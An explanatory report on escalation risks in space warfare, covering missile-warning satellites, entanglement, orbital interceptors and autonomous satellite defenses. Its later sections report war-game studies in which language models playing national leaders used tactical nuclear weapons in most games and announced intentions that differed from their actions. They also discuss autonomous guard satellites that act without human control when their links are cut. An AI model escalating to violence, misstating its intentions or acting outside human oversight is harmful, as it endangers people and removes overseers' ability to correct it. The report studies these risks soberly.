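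An attacker can avoid creating debris by using jammers, dazzling lasers or hacking. The threshold in the example then falls back to 50 percent, and it could fall further if the attacker also expects milder retaliation. Fear of debris therefore probably affects how states attack more than whether they attack. This is better for everyone else who uses those orbits, but the first attack could come sooner, because governments are more willing to jam a satellite early in a crisis than to shatter one. The victim would then have to judge, while its satellites were failing, whether the jamming was the whole attack or the start of a larger one.

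## Missile-warning satellites and the risk of nuclear war

That judgment is hardest when the failing satellite is one of the few that warn of nuclear missiles. A government that loses a communications satellite can usually send its messages another way. If it loses its missile-warning satellites, it loses the quickest evidence that nobody has launched a nuclear attack, and may have less than half an hour to decide what to do without it.

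### How the warning system works

A long-range missile is easiest to see during the three to five minutes its engines burn. The exhaust glows in short-wave infrared light, and a telescope in GEO can detect it about a minute after launch, once the missile has climbed above any cloud. On the American warning satellites of the 1970s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a mirror focused this light onto an array of detectors. Each satellite spun six times a minute, so the array swept the visible face of the Earth every ten seconds, and a bright spot that moved between sweeps was probably a rocket.

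The current American system, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), has ten main sensors. Six are on satellites in GEO, and four are on other satellites whose elongated orbits keep them over the far north most of the time. Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute, describes how the military uses them in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026). His institute obtained the 2011 instruction through a freedom-of-information request. Under the instruction, an area is fully covered for regional warning only if two satellites can see all of it, because two lines of sight fix a missile's position in three dimensions.

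When the engines stop, these satellites largely lose the missile and radars on the ground take over. A radar can't see past the horizon. If the Earth's radius is R and the missile is at height h, the farthest distance at which a radar can detect it is:

d = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

Because the Earth is curved, a ground-based radar can see a missile at an altitude of 300 km, roughly where a long-range missile's engines stop, from at most about 1,900 km away, measured along the ground. At 1,200 km, near the top of the missile's path, the limit is about 3,600 km. An American radar in Greenland may therefore not see a Russian missile until close to ten minutes after launch, while a satellite can report it after one minute.

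American commanders want both infrared satellites and radars to detect an attack before they tell the president that it is real. They call this dual phenomenology, and it works because the things that cause false alarms in an infrared telescope rarely cause them in a radar. In September 1983, sunlight on high clouds led the Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and radars later detected no missiles. In January 1995, Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, but Russia had no satellite watching the Norwegian Sea that could have shown whether American submarines were launching missiles there.

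A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in 10 or 15. Detection, radar confirmation and a conference call use up part of this time, and the order to fire has to go out several minutes before the warheads land. An American president who wanted to launch before losing any missiles would have perhaps ten minutes to decide, and almost none if the attack came from a nearby submarine.

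SBIRS also warns troops of shorter-range missiles, using the same satellites and ground station that it uses to warn of nuclear attack on the United States. Hayes finds that the instruction sets very different standards for the two kinds of warning. Regional commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed, whereas a warning of nuclear attack has to be unambiguous.

Russia and China have even fewer warning satellites. Russia launched six Tundra satellites into elongated orbits between 2015 and 2022, and some may no longer work. The Pentagon says China has at least three. China has traditionally planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating, which made early warning less urgent, but Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, thought it was considering a switch to launching its missiles while an attack was still on its way. Under that policy, China would depend heavily on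 a handful of satellites.

### Acton's argument about entanglement

*Escalation through Entanglement*, a 2018 article by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the best-known account of how an attack on missile-warning satellites could start a nuclear war that nobody wanted. Entanglement means that nuclear and conventional missions rely on the same satellites, or on ones that are easily confused. In a conventional war, one side might attack the other's warning or command satellites only to gain a conventional advantage, which Acton calls an "incidental attack". The victim, seeing only that its nuclear warning system is failing, may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming.

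The worry goes back at least to Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*, which the Atlantic Council (2021) lists among the most important works on the subject. Russian analysts share this worry, and warned in an assessment published by the Carnegie Moscow Center (2017) that entanglement could quickly and unintentionally turn a local conventional clash between great powers into a nuclear war.

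Acton's argument depends on four claims, and each is open to challenge.

SBIRS satellites clearly serve both nuclear and conventional missions. Acton expected Russian warning satellites, and possibly Chinese ones, to do the same if the United States deployed long-range hypersonic gliders with conventional warheads. Warning radars can barely detect such gliders, so infrared satellites would be the best way to detect their launch.

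The main objection is that the United States has started to separate nuclear from conventional missions. *Reversal of Nuclear-Conventional Entanglement in Outer Space* (Robert Samuel Wilson and Russell Rumbaugh, 2023) makes this case. In *The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector* (2026), Ayala Arboleda cites it for the point that the trend toward entanglement has reversed in specific cases, but he considers entanglement still widespread and likely to grow. Communications offer the clearest example of separation. The present AEHF satellites carry both nuclear orders and ordinary battlefield messages, and the Space Force is buying a dedicated fleet from Boeing for the nuclear part. Warning is harder to split because an infrared telescope detects every launch, whatever the missile carries, so a government would have to pay for two systems with the same view.

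An enemy would have a reason to attack missile-warning satellites even in a conventional war. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton gives the example of a war in Europe in which Russia attacks American warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past NATO's defenses. The satellites are also becoming easier to reach. Gallagher and Sankaran note that China and Russia are developing weapons that work at the altitudes where these satellites fly.

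One objection is that any sane attacker would know how dangerous it is to target missile-warning satellites. Raju and Wan (2024) take this objection seriously in *Escalation Risks at the Space–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They write that escalation may look unlikely if everyone understands the stakes. The gain from an attack might also be small, because missile defenses have their own radars and could keep working with less notice.

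The war in Ukraine has tested part of this claim, though with a ground-based radar rather than a satellite. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian missile-warning radar at Armavir. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so its reason was presumably conventional. The strike suggests that a country at war will attack a nuclear warning sensor if it expects to benefit. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but this is weaker evidence about a war between nuclear powers, because Russia had no reason to fear a Ukrainian nuclear attack.

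A country whose missile-warning satellites were attacked would interpret the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. Official policy encourages this interpretation. The 2018 American nuclear policy review listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons. Russia's 2020 policy also listed attacks on sites whose disruption would undermine a nuclear response. Acton objected to the American threat in War on the Rocks. He argued that it would make some sense if the satellites only warned of nuclear attacks, because then an enemy attacking them could only be preparing for nuclear war. But SBIRS, the American warning system, also triggers defenses against conventional missiles, so an enemy has another reason to attack it.

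One objection to Acton is that American leaders who know their satellites have a conventional job should also know that an enemy might attack the satellites for conventional reasons, and so shouldn't assume the worst. Acton accepts that such awareness would help, and his simplest recommendation is to make officials more aware.

The misreading would push the victim toward using nuclear weapons, and Acton describes several ways this could happen. The victim may fear losing its missiles on the ground and fire them first. It may misinterpret the attacker's intentions. Or it may think it is running out of time to limit the damage of a nuclear war, for example by destroying enemy launchers while its sensors still work.

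Submarines should ease much of the fear of losing missiles to a first strike. The United States keeps a large share of its warheads at sea, where an attacker couldn't find them, so a president without warning satellites could wait and still retaliate. This is less reassuring for Russia, which keeps a larger share of its warheads on land, and for China, whose submarines are fewer and easier to track. Submarines also don't remove the pressure to strike before the chance to limit damage passes, because the ability to retaliate later doesn't help with that.

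The argument requires all four claims to hold in the same war, so the outcome it describes is improbable even if each claim is fairly plausible. Nobody has observed the full sequence, and in the case of the Armavir strike it failed at the third step.

### Where the red lines are

In SIPRI's study, Raju and Wan add to Acton's argument by describing several ways a clash in orbit could reach the nuclear level. A state might attack, or appear about to attack, a satellite that its rival considers vital. It might use satellites to support a conventional attack, making them targets. A confrontation that begins in orbit, such as an anti-satellite test, might draw a conventional response on Earth, and a war on Earth might spread to orbit.

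Which of these leads to nuclear use would depend on the satellite's importance, the kind of weapon, whether the victim can identify the attacker and what else is happening at the time. The governments concerned have deliberately kept their limits vague. American documents refer to "certain" space objects and attacks with "strategic effect" but don't specify which ones qualify. Russia's 2014 military doctrine lists disruption of the country's missile-warning or space-monitoring systems as a military threat. China says less than either, and Raju and Wan find it unclear whether the same limits apply to it, although they expect a harsh response to an attack on its nuclear command system.

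Vague limits may deter an enemy from testing them, but an enemy who wants to stay below them has to guess where they are. An officer planning to jam a satellite that carries both battlefield and nuclear messages can't look up whether that would cross a limit. Wan (2026) finds in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* that governments have still not thoroughly explored these risks in their own policies or in talks with one another.

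### What a silent satellite tells its owner

A little probability shows how much the owner's own assumptions matter. Suppose that a government puts the chance of an imminent nuclear attack at 1 percent when one of its few warning satellites goes silent. It thinks that an enemy about to attack would disable the satellite half the time, and that otherwise there is a 1 percent chance of its failing in the same period. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then gives:

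(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 34 percent

One failure has raised the estimate from 1 percent to 34. The satellite's silence is 50 times likelier if an attack is coming than if it isn't, and this ratio does most of the work. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Situation | Estimate before | Chance of silence if a nuclear attack is coming | Chance of silence otherwise | Estimate after |
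|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, one of a few satellites | 1% | 50% | 1% | 34% |
| Conventional war, owner ignores conventional motives | 5% | 50% | 1% | 72% |
| Conventional war, owner allows for them | 5% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Peacetime, one of 100 satellites | 1% | 63% | 63% | 1% |

The second and third rows describe the same war and the same silent satellite, and differ only in whether the owner has considered that the enemy might want to blind its missile defenses. Entanglement therefore has two opposite effects. It makes the satellite more likely to fail, because it gives the enemy a conventional reason to attack it, but it also gives the owner an explanation for the failure other than a coming nuclear strike. The danger is greatest when the enemy attacks for the conventional reason and the owner doesn't consider it.

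Radars can detect missiles that are already in flight. Suppose that if the enemy had disabled the satellite to hide a launch, radars would detect the attack within 15 minutes 95 percent of the time. If they detect nothing by then, the 34 percent in the first row falls to about 2.5 percent. But waiting that long uses up half of a long-range missile's flight time, and the enemy could still launch an hour later.

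If each of 100 satellites has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given period, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will be out of service. Losing one is therefore very weak evidence of an attack, and the owner's estimate of the probability of an attack stays at about 1 percent. Chance would be a poor explanation for five or more failing together, however, because that would happen less than 0.4 percent of the time. A large constellation thus prevents a single broken satellite from causing alarm, but its owner could still conclude that it is under attack.

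### Moving warning into low orbit

The United States is building such a constellation. The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, launched eight experimental missile-tracking satellites into low orbit in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2025 it had ordered 154 more in three batches, of 28, 54 and 72, for launch over the second half of the decade. Ayala Arboleda reports that no satellite now in low orbit is believed to have a role in early warning of nuclear attack, so the president still relies on satellites in higher orbits.

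Falling costs have made the change possible. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) compare the French SPOT imaging satellites of the late 1980s, which weighed 1,800 kg and cost $200 million each, with a modern commercial SkySat, which weighs 110 kg, costs less than $5 million and resolves details 20 times smaller. Launching a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs $1,500 on a Falcon Heavy. But the prices that the Space Development Agency paid per missile-warning satellite showed no clear trend as of July 2025, according to *Missile Warning Satellites*, a report by GAO, the U.S. Congress's audit agency.

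Fetter and Sankaran expect that large constellations could make nuclear warning and command harder to destroy. In a remark quoted by the Atlantic Council, General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, asked how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread over 400 of them. Satellites in low orbit are also close enough to track a hypersonic glider or a missile after its engines stop, which is difficult from GEO.

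An enemy who wants only a brief gap has an easier task. A satellite 1,000 km up can see about 7 percent of the Earth's surface, so with 54 satellites spread evenly, about four are in view of any one missile base. Destroying those four at the right moment would open a gap over the base until others arrived a few minutes later, and a missile's engines burn for only three to five minutes. Satellites in higher orbits would still see the launch, which is a good reason to keep them. At 1,000 km, the wreckage would also stay in orbit for a thousand years or more.

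Adding satellites does not fix other weaknesses. A cyberattack could still disable many satellites at once, the pattern of failure that would most alarm an owner. A nuclear explosion in low orbit would also do far more damage to this layer than to satellites in GEO.

The new layer will probably also increase entanglement. The agency designed it both to warn of launches and to guide missile defenses, so an enemy fighting a conventional war will have more reason to attack it. Losing a few of its satellites would be less alarming than losing one SBIRS satellite, but it would also happen more often.

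### Interceptors in orbit

Golden Dome, President Donald Trump's program for a missile shield over the United States, would be the most ambitious use of this tracking data. Its central element would be weapons in orbit that strike missiles shortly after launch. The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes plans for hundreds or possibly thousands of interceptors. The Pentagon puts the program's cost at about $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

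An interceptor that can hit a missile can in principle hit a satellite. The satellite is the easier target in most respects, because trackers can predict its path days ahead, while a missile is accelerating and must be hit within a few minutes. Designs for interceptors that hit long-range missiles while their engines burn commonly have a delta-v of around 4 km/s. Climbing from a 300 km orbit to the height of GEO takes only about 2.4 km/s, so such an interceptor might be able to reach the missile-warning satellites there after coasting for a little over five hours. An interceptor designed to work for minutes might not have the batteries or sensors for the trip, but an adversary couldn't rule it out by looking at the interceptor.

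The interceptors would also be attractive targets early in a war. In the design with 2,000 interceptors described earlier, neighboring groups along an orbit are 2,100 km apart, so one passes a given point about every four and a half minutes. Destroying one group would lengthen that interval to nine minutes, which is longer than a missile's engines burn. Neighboring orbits would cover part of the gap, so an attacker might need to destroy two or three groups, but not the whole shield.

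An attack on the interceptors would have to come just before the missile launch, because the gap it opened would soon move away as the satellites orbited. So if interceptors over Russian or Chinese missile fields suddenly failed, American leaders would have good reason to suspect that a nuclear launch was minutes away. Russia and China, in turn, fear that the interceptors would stop the few missiles they had left after an American first strike. Russia's 2020 nuclear policy lists missile defenses in space among the dangers that its nuclear weapons are meant to deter.

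Golden Dome's interceptors are still at an early stage. The Space Force has committed $3.2 billion to 12 companies for parts of the system and hopes for a first test in 2028. SpaceX and Northrop Grumman finished important ground tests in August (Mullick, 2026, *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*). That month, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said that it had committed 90 percent of its funding (Aerospace America, 2026, *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says*). The operational constellation described in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles) does not yet exist, and Congress has been lukewarm about paying for it.

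China may have tested such a weapon first. Three people familiar with the test told Reuters that in late October 2026 a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth. They didn't know whether it hit. Public evidence of the test is limited. The tracking company LeoLabs saw slight signs of unusual behavior on September 2 and October 27 but said it couldn't link them to the reported test (Novelly, 2026, *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*). Independent observers found that the satellite's path lined up with a missile launch from Taiyuan on October 31 (Trevithick, 2026, *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*), though nobody has confirmed that the launch was part of the test. The Pentagon said it was aware of the incident.

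After one test, China is still far from having a missile shield. Victoria Samson told Reuters that China would face the same problem as the United States, since covering the whole planet takes thousands of interceptors. Attacking satellites takes far fewer. A country with 20 interceptors would have almost no defense against missiles but could threaten every warning satellite its rival has, if the interceptors could reach them. American officials already regard the Chinese technology as a threat to their satellites.

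### An unexplained approach to a warning satellite

A crisis over a warning satellite can start without anyone firing a weapon. Raju and Wan give the example of one country's spacecraft approaching a rival's warning satellite without coordination. Countries already inspect each other's satellites in GEO, so most such approaches are presumably for surveillance. But the satellite's owner has to decide whether a particular approach is surveillance or a threat, and the flight path alone isn't enough to tell.

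The approach also changes how a government would interpret a later failure. Suppose the government that puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 1 percent believes a spacecraft would approach its warning satellite half the time before an attack and 5 percent of the time otherwise. The approach alone raises its estimate to 9 percent. If the satellite then goes silent, and silence is still 50 times as likely before an attack, the estimate rises to 83 percent. That is probably too high, since even a spacecraft with no hostile purpose might collide with the satellite. If one innocent approach in ten silenced the satellite, the estimate would fall back to 34 percent, which is still alarming for a government with minutes to decide.

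Normally the owner could ask officials in the other country, who could explain the maneuver or order the spacecraft to back off to show that they meant no harm. Both remedies are weaker if the spacecraft chooses its own maneuvers. The officials might truthfully say that they had ordered no approach, and the owner could not tell a software fault from a lie. Such faults are realistic. DART, for example, collided with the satellite it was meant to approach.

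Recalling the spacecraft might not work either. A satellite owner who feared an attack might jam the spacecraft's radio links as a natural defense. Jamming would stop a ground-commanded craft from receiving an order to attack, but an autonomous one could carry on. Its own government could no longer call it back, which might have been the last chance to prevent an attack.

The remaining options are poor. The owner could move the warning satellite, but firing its thrusters could disturb the telescope when a clear view matters most. The owner could send a guard satellite to block the approaching satellite, but that might cause the collision it was meant to prevent. Attacking the approaching satellite would be the surest protection, but if that satellite was only taking photographs, the owner would have started a war in orbit.

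An agreed keep-out zone around warning satellites would make innocent approaches less likely. Designers could also program a spacecraft to retreat whenever it loses contact with the ground, but this would calm a crisis only if the other side knew about the rule and believed it.

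## Automated decisions in a space crisis

Engineers who program a spacecraft to retreat if it loses contact with the ground make that decision long before the software carries it out in a crisis. Armed forces could automate many more decisions this way, including whether to jam or ram an approaching craft. Some analysts fear that this would push governments toward attacking first.

Some analysts argue that an attack in orbit can finish before people on the ground understand what is happening, so governments will let software respond for them. They expect the software to sometimes mistake a harmless act for an attack, because an inspection and an attack begin the same way. Rivals know this, so they expect to be hit by mistake and would rather strike first. Ören (2025) sets out much of this reasoning in *Rethinking strategic stability in space through technologically dynamic deterrence model*.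 He warns that an algorithm could disable a satellite based on its reading of a threat and start an escalation faster than people can interpret it. He expects that commanders will therefore need to issue rules of engagement in advance.

The conclusion needs every step to hold, and some hold much better than others.

### When a crew is too slow

*Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, published in The Space Review, opens with an American missile-warning satellite in GEO that has only seconds to escape an approaching craft. The article attributes the loss of human control to a "massive light-time delay", but a radio signal travels to GEO and back in about a quarter of a second. Nearly all the delay comes from people, who have to notice the threat, work out the geometry and get approval. A government could shorten that delay considerably without autonomy by authorizing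 a duty officer to act.

How much time the owner has depends mostly on where the weapon starts.

| What the owner faces | Time from first clear sign to damage | What a faster decision could change |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer or ground laser | None | Limits the damage, by changing frequency or closing a shutter |
| Spacecraft 500 m away, closing at 10 m/s | 50 seconds | Allows a dodge, a block or a shot |
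| Missile fired at a satellite in LEO | 5 to 15 minutes | Starts a dodge some minutes sooner |
| Missile fired at a satellite in GEO | Hours | Little |
| Spacecraft on the far side of the same low orbit | A day and a half to two weeks | Almost nothing |
| Spacecraft 10 degrees away in GEO | About eight days | Almost nothing |

Jackal's crew took just under 30 minutes to prepare and check a plan in July. In that time a craft closing at 10 meters per second covers 18 km, so a crew that slow could respond only to attackers that started farther out. If officers had approved a set of responses beforehand and the crew needed five minutes, the distance would shrink to 3 km. (These figures ignore the orbital terms, which would bend the attacker's path considerably over half an hour.)

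People are too slow to respond to weapons that act at once from the ground and to spacecraft that a rival has already parked nearby. In October, Cosmos 2612 came within 26 to 470 meters of the American radar satellite. At 10 meters per second it could have covered that distance in 3 to 47 seconds, too fast for any crew to respond. But the approach had taken days, time the satellite's owner could have used to move it, protest or ask for help. Faster software would mainly make up for having let the other craft get so close.

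### What advocates want software to do

Advocates of autonomy mostly argue that the United States will lose without it. In *Agentic AI*, a SpaceNews article, Armagno and Crider (2026) write that the speed of decision will determine the future of space warfare. Both are retired Space Force generals who are now partners at the consultancy Elara Nova. They argue that human operators will be unable to manage constellations that grow to thousands of satellites maneuvering and responding to threats. Software on each satellite, they write, could detect threats, coordinate maneuvers with its neighbors and keep the network working through jamming, hacking or physical attack. They point to China's experiments with computing in orbit and conclude that space superiority "will belong to the nation that fields it first."

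They also want people to keep "ultimate decision authority" in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that milliseconds can decide a mission, since nobody can make a decision that fast. But a craft closing at 10 meters per second moves only one centimeter in a millisecond, so outside electronic warfare, human authority is more practical than they suggest.

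Industry is less cautious. Courtney Sayles of Scout Space said at a February symposium that to fight on both offense and defense "you need to apply autonomy across the board" (SatNews, 2026). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, makes a narrower case for using AI on satellites and on the ground to speed up decisions and help satellites survive.

Most actions that help a satellite survive threaten nobody. If a satellite switches frequency, shuts its camera or moves aside and the threat turns out to be imaginary, it has done no harm beyond wasting some propellant. An enemy could drain the propellant with repeated feints, which would be a real harm but a much smaller one than a mistaken attack. A government could let software take these defensive actions and still require a person to approve jamming or ramming.

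Whether governments will stop there is harder to predict. The Space Force wants to extend R2C2, a new control system built for satellites that must move often, to all the satellites flown by its orbital warfare unit (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Space Force Is Testing AI to Automate Ops—and Eyeing More*). Controllers who learn to trust software with routine maneuvers will probably be more willing to trust it with a guard satellite.

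### Why onboard defense might calm a crisis

A satellite that can defend itself without orders is harder to disable by attacking its ground station or jamming its links. Suppose an attacker can cut the links four times in five. A guard satellite that needs orders, and wins 83 percent of its encounters when it gets them, would then win only 17 percent (0.2 × 0.83). One that acts on its own would still win 83 percent. The 83 percent comes from simulations with perfect information, so the real difference would be smaller, but the autonomous satellite would still win more often.

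Automated satellite defenses could also reduce panic. A president whose warning satellites can protect themselves for an hour has less reason to act in the first five minutes. Software that reacts quickly gives leaders more time to decide, much as hiding missiles on submarines does.

However, a government out of contact with its autonomous guard satellites could assure a rival in good faith that it had attacked nothing, then learn when the link returned that one of them had rammed another satellite half an hour earlier.

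### How often software would attack by mistake

Suppose a guard makes a mistaken hostile response in 0.1 percent of its encounters with harmless spacecraft. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in n encounters is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If errors are independent and occur in about one of every 1,000 encounters, the chance of at least one error in 500 encounters is 39 percent. A hundred guard satellites that each met five foreign craft a year would have 500 encounters annually. Reducing the chance to 1 percent would require an error rate of about one in 50,000.

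Very low error rates in automated systems are hard to prove. If a system passes N independent trials without an error, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/N. Showing a rate under 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 error-free trials, and showing a rate under one in 50,000 takes about 150,000. Only simulation can supply that many trials, and it tests the software against situations its designers thought of.

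In Iraq in 2003, the U.S. Army's Patriot batteries, which can engage incoming missiles with little human input, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later noted that with 60 Patriot units and some 41,000 allied flights, there had been millions of chances for a mistake, so even very rare failures could be expected to kill someone.

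How many of a guard's attacks are mistakes also depends on how common real attacks are. Suppose the software responds to 95 percent of real attacks and to 0.1 percent of harmless approaches:

| Approaches that are real attacks | Share of hostile responses that are mistaken |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (peacetime) | 51% |
| 1 in 100 (crisis) | 9% |
| 1 in 10 (war) | 1% |

Automatic weapons software that makes mostly justified attacks in war will make mostly mistaken ones in peacetime. Keeping the weapons switched off until fighting starts would prevent those peacetime mistakes, but leaders will want to turn them on during the crisis that precedes a war. A rival who thinks leaders are about to turn them on has a reason to attack while they are still off.

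Enemies can also cause mistakes on purpose. DeLaine Mayer notes in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that an attacker may alter or erase a satellite's diagnostic data, leaving its operators unsure whether it has malfunctioned or been tampered with. Software that relied on those data could not tell either. In a letter to the Pentagon about autonomous weapons in general, U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries could deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. In orbit, a state could fly a harmless craft past a guard satellite that is quick to fire, so that other countries see it attack without cause.

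People would not necessarily do better. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, because they believed it was diving at them. The ship's radar system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. A fair test would compare the software with a frightened crew that has a minute to decide, but nobody has published such a comparison for satellites. Software does have a disadvantage that crews lack, because guard satellites that run the same program share its faults. A single error could make a hundred of them misjudge the same kind of approach on the same day.

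### When two automated defenses meet

One side's automated responses may also trigger the other's. Suppose an inspection craft belonging to country A dodges some debris and passes 2 km from a satellite belonging to country B. B's guard satellite moves between them, as its rules require. A's software detects a foreign craft approaching its own and jams the guard's sensors. B's software classifies jamming as an attack, so it jams A's other satellites nearby. Both systems have acted as their designers intended, without a decision by either government.

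Something similar happened in 2011, when two Amazon booksellers priced their copies of the biology textbook *The Making of a Fly* by formula. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of adjustments therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent, and by the time the biologist Michael Eisen looked into them, one copy was listed at $23.7 million.

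The same arithmetic applies to retaliation. If program A answers each provocation with a response a times as strong, and program B answers with one b times as strong, each full round multiplies the intensity by a × b. When both respond 20 percent harder than they were hit, each round multiplies it by 1.44, and after five rounds the exchange is about six times as intense. If each reply takes ten seconds, those five rounds take 100 seconds. The exchange dies out when a × b is less than 1. For example, if A responds 1.5 times as strongly, B can still end the exchange by responding 0.6 times as strongly, since the product is 0.9.

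Orbital motion slows some of these exchanges. In 100 seconds, the satellites in the Stanford simulations could move only 50 meters off course, so an exchange of blocking maneuvers would unfold slowly enough for people to notice it. Jammers aren't limited in this way and could go from a first response to jamming a whole group of satellites in the same 100 seconds. Designers can also cap the strongest response the software may choose, which stops the escalation at that level, but the other side can't see the cap and may not believe it exists.

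### Whether a rival would strike earlier

The last step of the argument is the weakest, at least when the automation protects satellites. A government that fears another country's automated defenses will fire too readily can keep its spacecraft away from them. Attacking them would certainly provoke the response it was trying to avoid. Keeping away is harder in GEO, where satellites sometimes have to drift past each other.

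In the earlier invented example, a government's threshold for striking first is a 50 percent chance of being attacked. Suppose it puts that chance at 45 percent and waits. It then learns that the enemy has automated its guards, and estimates a 10 percent chance that they will respond by mistake even if no attack is planned. Its estimate of being hit rises to 50.5 percent (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.1), just past the threshold. But the same guards would also make its own first strike less effective. If they cut the result of striking first from 60 to 50, the threshold rises to 63 percent and the government keeps waiting. Counting a mistaken response as equal to a full attack also exaggerates the danger, since one rammed satellite is a much smaller loss than a coordinated strike.

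Automating the attacking craft has the opposite effect. With swarms waiting beside both sides' satellites, the threshold in this example fell to 28 percent, so the same government, with its estimate still at 45 percent, would strike even with no fear of accidents. A rival may be unable to tell which kind of automation it faces, and a cautious one would plan for the worse kind.

### Language models in simulated crises

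Researchers have run a series of war games in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots, played national leaders. The results were alarming enough to make headlines.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose to give way entirely. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost when games were open-ended, but it became much more aggressive when it knew the game had a fixed end.

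Other experiments show that a model's tendency to escalate depends heavily on which model is used and how it is instructed. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) gave seven models 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter reused the war-game design of an earlier study that had found frequent escalation, and substantially reduced the escalation with two simple, non-technical changes. A tendency that such changes can reduce is easier to fix than a deep one, but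 a careless user could also bring it back.

Few of these experiments include people for comparison. One that does, the earlier *Human vs. Machine* (2024) by Max Lamparth and colleagues, gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with details of the scenario.

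Little of this applies directly to the software that flies a satellite. The planner in the Stanford simulations doesn't model its opponent's politics, has no nuclear option, and doesn't become frustrated when it loses. Its mistakes would come from bad sensor data or a badly chosen threshold, which text-based war games don't test. Language models are also unlikely to take over this work soon. Kratos' *AI Underpins the Pentagon's Space Ambitions* quotes Derek Tournear, then head of the Space Development Agency, as expecting little immediate use of AI for flying and controlling satellites.

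The results matter more for the people on the ground. Armagno and Crider want "agentic" systems, which they say rely on language models, to interpret sensor data, detect emerging threats and generate responses. An officer with ten minutes to decide would then choose from a machine's list. If the list leans toward escalation, the officer may too, even though a person makes every decision. Military versions could also behave differently from the commercial models in the experiments. Armagno and Crider cite a study in which some American models refused up to 98 percent of military questions, and treat those refusals as an obstacle to overcome.

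### Current rules on human control

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, dates from 2012. The Pentagon last revised it in January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive permits such weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A system that can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander set must break it off or ask an operator for further input.

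The directive covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force, so it applies to a satellite that jams others. But it exempts autonomous weapons from the senior review when they use such force against equipment. If America's undisclosed weapons in orbit are jammers, as Samson guesses, the Pentagon could presumably let them choose their own targets without that review. The directive also leaves out unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, so it does not cover an autonomous inspection craft, even though an unexplained approach by one may start a crisis.

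Policy alone also keeps some weapons semi-autonomous when they could already act fully on their own, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A rival watching through a telescope can't see that policy, so it has to plan for what the hardware could do if the policy changes. Software on the ground is another gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that programs that fuse sensor data and select targets should count as weapons themselves, wherever the missile or jammer is.

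The directive is now under revision. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update it and told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. The 2023 text is still the latest publicly known version. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A guard satellite that keeps fighting after an enemy jams its links doesn't meet that definition during the jamming, when its owner would need the satellite most.

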